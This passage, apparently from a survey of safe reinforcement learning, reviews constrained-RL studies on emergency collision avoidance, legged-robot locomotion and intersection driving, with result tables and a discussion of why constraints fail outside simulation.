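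*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the most everyday machine of these studies, a production car of about 2.2 tonnes. The car has to swerve around a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead and return to its lane on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3. At 15 m/s it needs about 38 metres to stop on this surface, so braking alone is barely enough, if at all.

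A hard swerve can avoid an obstacle and still send the car into a spin. A single safety value, h, therefore combines the clearance between the car and the obstacle with a measure of how stable the car's sideways and turning motion is. A reachability function, V, then estimates the worst value that h will reach.

V was learned from more than 300 real avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers, which yielded about 4.4 million data points after mirroring and shifting. The policy was trained in a simulator, using SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier. Its cost is zero while V ≤ 0, then rises with V to a maximum of 1. The policy only steers, and a separate controller regulates the speed.

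The simulated tests compared this design with two variants, over ten random seeds.

| Cost signal and multiplier rule | No collision | Reached the target | Mean steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, PID | 100% | 100% | 0.093 rad |
| Current margin only, PID | 100% | 70% | 0.103 rad |
| Reachability, dual ascent | 100% | 90% | 0.115 rad |

No variant hit the obstacle, so the study gives no evidence that reachability or PID control prevents collisions. Both seem to help the car recover afterwards, since it had to stay on the road and roughly straight to reach the target. But with ten seeds, the gap between 90% and 100% may be a single run. The reward also included a penalty for collisions, and the study did not test plain SAC for comparison, so the cost limit may not be the reason the car avoided the obstacle.

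Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with a conventional system that plans a path and tracks it with model predictive control, on a test track with the car's electronic stability control switched off. Both avoided the obstacle. The learned policy's peak steering angle was 5.0°, against 11.3° for the conventional system. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s against 1.24 m/s, and its peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second against 32.1. These differences are more convincing than the policy's slightly better values of V, the quantity it had trained on, because they are large and in ordinary physical quantities. But they present a single comparison and don't say how many times they ran each system.

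### Legged robots and on-policy learners

Much of the work on constrained learning for legged robots uses on-policy methods instead of SAC. Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020) used a version of PPO in *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion*, an early treatment of walking as a constrained problem. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) used a modified log-barrier method, also on-policy, to train controllers for several legged robots.

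In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (2023), Lee, Schroth and colleagues in Marco Hutter's group at ETH Zürich compared five main constrained algorithms on a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot whose joint speeds had to stay below 6 radians per second. The table gives the best run of each method. "Normalised" means the algorithm rescales reward and cost signals to a common size before weighing them.

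| Method | How it handles the limit | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 24.96 | 533 |
| Normalised P3O | Fixed weight on predicted excess | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| Normalised IPO | Log barrier plus a recovery term | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| CRPO | Pursues reward or reduces cost, in turn | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | Solves for a better policy, then fits the network | 22.65 | 15.8 |

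Constraints removed nearly all the violations and reduced the reward only slightly. The group chose normalised P3O, which worked at the first attempt with a penalty weight of 1. The learned multiplier, λ, was harder to set up. When it started near its usual initial value with a cost limit of zero, the reward collapsed to 1.69, and the team needed several further attempts to find a good starting point. As with the zero limit on the electricity feeders, λ could only rise. A hand-set weight therefore worked better on this problem than the learned multiplier, which is meant to make hand-set weights unnecessary, mainly because normalisation had already put reward and cost on the same scale.

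For the hardware test, the researchers used normalised P3O to train a constrained policy in simulation for a robot with wheels on its legs, then sent the robot over a 20-centimetre block at a commanded 1 m/s. The constrained policy slowed down before stepping off the block, while an ordinary PPO policy with penalty terms sped up. The constrained policy kept joint torques within the limit but briefly exceeded the joint-speed limit twice. This was tolerable because the researchers had set the speed limit in training at 6 radians per second, and the real joints can reach about 8. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the published version of the study, covers three robot models.

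Later work has tried even simpler methods. In *CaT* (2024), each time the robot violates a constraint, it has some chance of losing all its future reward. This requires only a small change to PPO. In simulation, ending the episode at every violation failed completely, probably because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and never gets far enough to learn. With the random version, a robot learned to cross a parkour course. *ECO* (2026) applies an energy constraint to humanoid walking.

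#### When SAC's data efficiency matters

SAC's main advantage over these methods is that it needs fewer steps, but this matters less when a fast simulator can run each step quickly. One training round in the ETH study took about 0.9 seconds, most of it spent on simulation. At that rate, a run of 800 rounds, the length of the published learning curves, takes about 12 minutes. Even if SAC needed only a tenth of the data, it could save no more than about 11 minutes of computing.

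Abundant fresh data also eases two problems of constrained SAC: multipliers updated from old transitions and critics that underestimate cost. An on-policy method therefore seems the better default for a legged robot with a good simulator. This conclusion rests on the methods' trade-offs rather than on a measured comparison, because none of the five algorithms in the ETH study was off-policy.

The case for SAC is stronger when data is hard to collect, as it was with the coffee-pouring arm and would be with a simulator that takes seconds per step. Kinzel, in a thesis on training four-legged robots in the real world, likewise thinks reinforcement learning has been kept in simulators by its need for large amounts of data. The emergency-steering study had little need for SAC, because its simulated car was a simple model with three degrees of freedom, and a computer could run thousands of copies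 of it.

### Why a constraint can fail outside the simulator

A policy that maximises reward under a binding limit ends up exactly at the limit. This leaves no margin, so small differences between the simulator and the machine tend to cause violations.

Delay is the simplest case. A policy trained without it learns to brake too late. The car from the earlier braking example travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and so needs 40 metres to stop. Without delay, it stops 1 metre short of an obstacle if it starts braking 41 metres away. If sensing, computing and actuation together take 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 metres before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s.

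Sensor noise does harm even if it averages zero. If the car aims to stop 1 metre short and its position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, about 2% of stops end in contact. Noise also makes a policy's commands jitter from step to step. Bohez and colleagues warn that rapid, large changes in control signals wear out hardware and excite vibrations that a simple simulator may not model.

Actuator limits can change which states are safe. If worn brakes slow the car at only 4.5 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 40 to 44 metres. At a gap of 41 metres, the car can no longer avoid the collision, but the cost critic, trained with the stronger brakes, still rates that state as safe. Similarly, the A1's leaps were weak because the same motor command produced less forward motion on the real robot.

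Designers have several ways to prepare a policy for the limits of real hardware. The ETH group trained with limits set 25% below the joints' physical limits. They also limited how quickly commands could change, because real motors can't follow abrupt changes. Jiang and colleagues passed each steering command through a model of the steering system's lag, so that the policy learned to steer early enough.

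Another common method, used in the A1 study, is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as mass and friction between simulated episodes. It makes a policy less dependent on any one simulator, but the policy can meet a limit on the average cost while exceeding it in some versions. Suppose ten simulated versions of a motor are equally likely. Nine of them incur a cost of 0.2 and the tenth incurs 0.7. The average is 0.25, so a limit of 0.25 is met and dual ascent does not raise the multiplier, even though the real motor may resemble the tenth version. Applying CVaR across the versions, or giving each its own multiplier, would be safer but would reduce the reward somewhat.

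### Busy intersections in simulation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) have so far tested the driving framework in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* only in Highway-Env, a traffic simulator. In both tests, a car must cross a four-lane intersection that has no traffic lights. The car is given a random destination in moderate traffic in the first test, and must turn left in the second, in denser traffic than it usually met in training.

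The framework trains SAC to maximise the average return over the worst quarter of outcomes, without a cost limit or multiplier. It uses five critics that each predict a distribution of returns. A high-order control barrier function then corrects the chosen action. High-order barriers also work when a control affects distance only indirectly, as acceleration does. The correction becomes stricter when the critics disagree or predict widely spread outcomes.

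Each cell gives the share of successful crossings, then the share of violations. A violation here is a collision or a breach of traffic rules that ends the episode. The study doesn't report collisions separately.

| Method | Random destination | Dense left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 75.4%, 21.1% | 61.3%, 35.3% |
| Single multiplier | 74.5%, 12.4% | 67.8%, 23.1% |
| State-wise multipliers (feasible actor-critic) | 64.4%, 13.6% | 56.1%, 22.3% |
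| Safety layer with a linear cost model | 77.3%, 22.5% | 63.3%, 36.1% |
| Safety layer with repeated gradient corrections | 88.5%, 11.5% | 81.6%, 16.5% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0%, 15.0% | 36.9%, 15.8% |
| Full framework, better of two barrier types | 92.3%, 4.5% | 86.3%, 7.9% |

Policies trained with state-wise multipliers did no better in the easier test than those trained with a single multiplier, and they got stuck more often, in 22% of episodes against 13%. The linear safety layer was no safer than plain SAC, which is consistent with its reliance on an accurate slope. The single multiplier also seems to have exceeded its cost limit of 0.2. A crash or road departure has a cost of 5, so if these made up the whole violation rate of 12.4%, they would add about 0.6 to the average cost before discounting. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

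In ablations on the first test, the risk-averse critics without the barrier cut the violation rate to 10.1%, about half that of plain SAC. Adding the adaptive barrier cut it to 4.5%. A barrier with fixed strictness had almost the same violation rate, 4.6%, but the car mostly stood still and crossed successfully in only 9% of episodes.

The adaptive barrier avoids this deadlock by giving up part of its guarantee. It tightens only when uncertainty is above its 95th percentile. Below that level it adds slack to the inequality, so the car can leave the safe set slightly even when the barrier's model of the traffic is exact. A violation rate of 4.5% in simulation is far too high for a public road, and the simulator leaves out most of the hardware problems above. Computing an action took up to 60 milliseconds on a server processor with a high-end graphics card. At its average speed of 7.3 m/s,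 the car would travel up to another 0.44 metres in that time before it could react.
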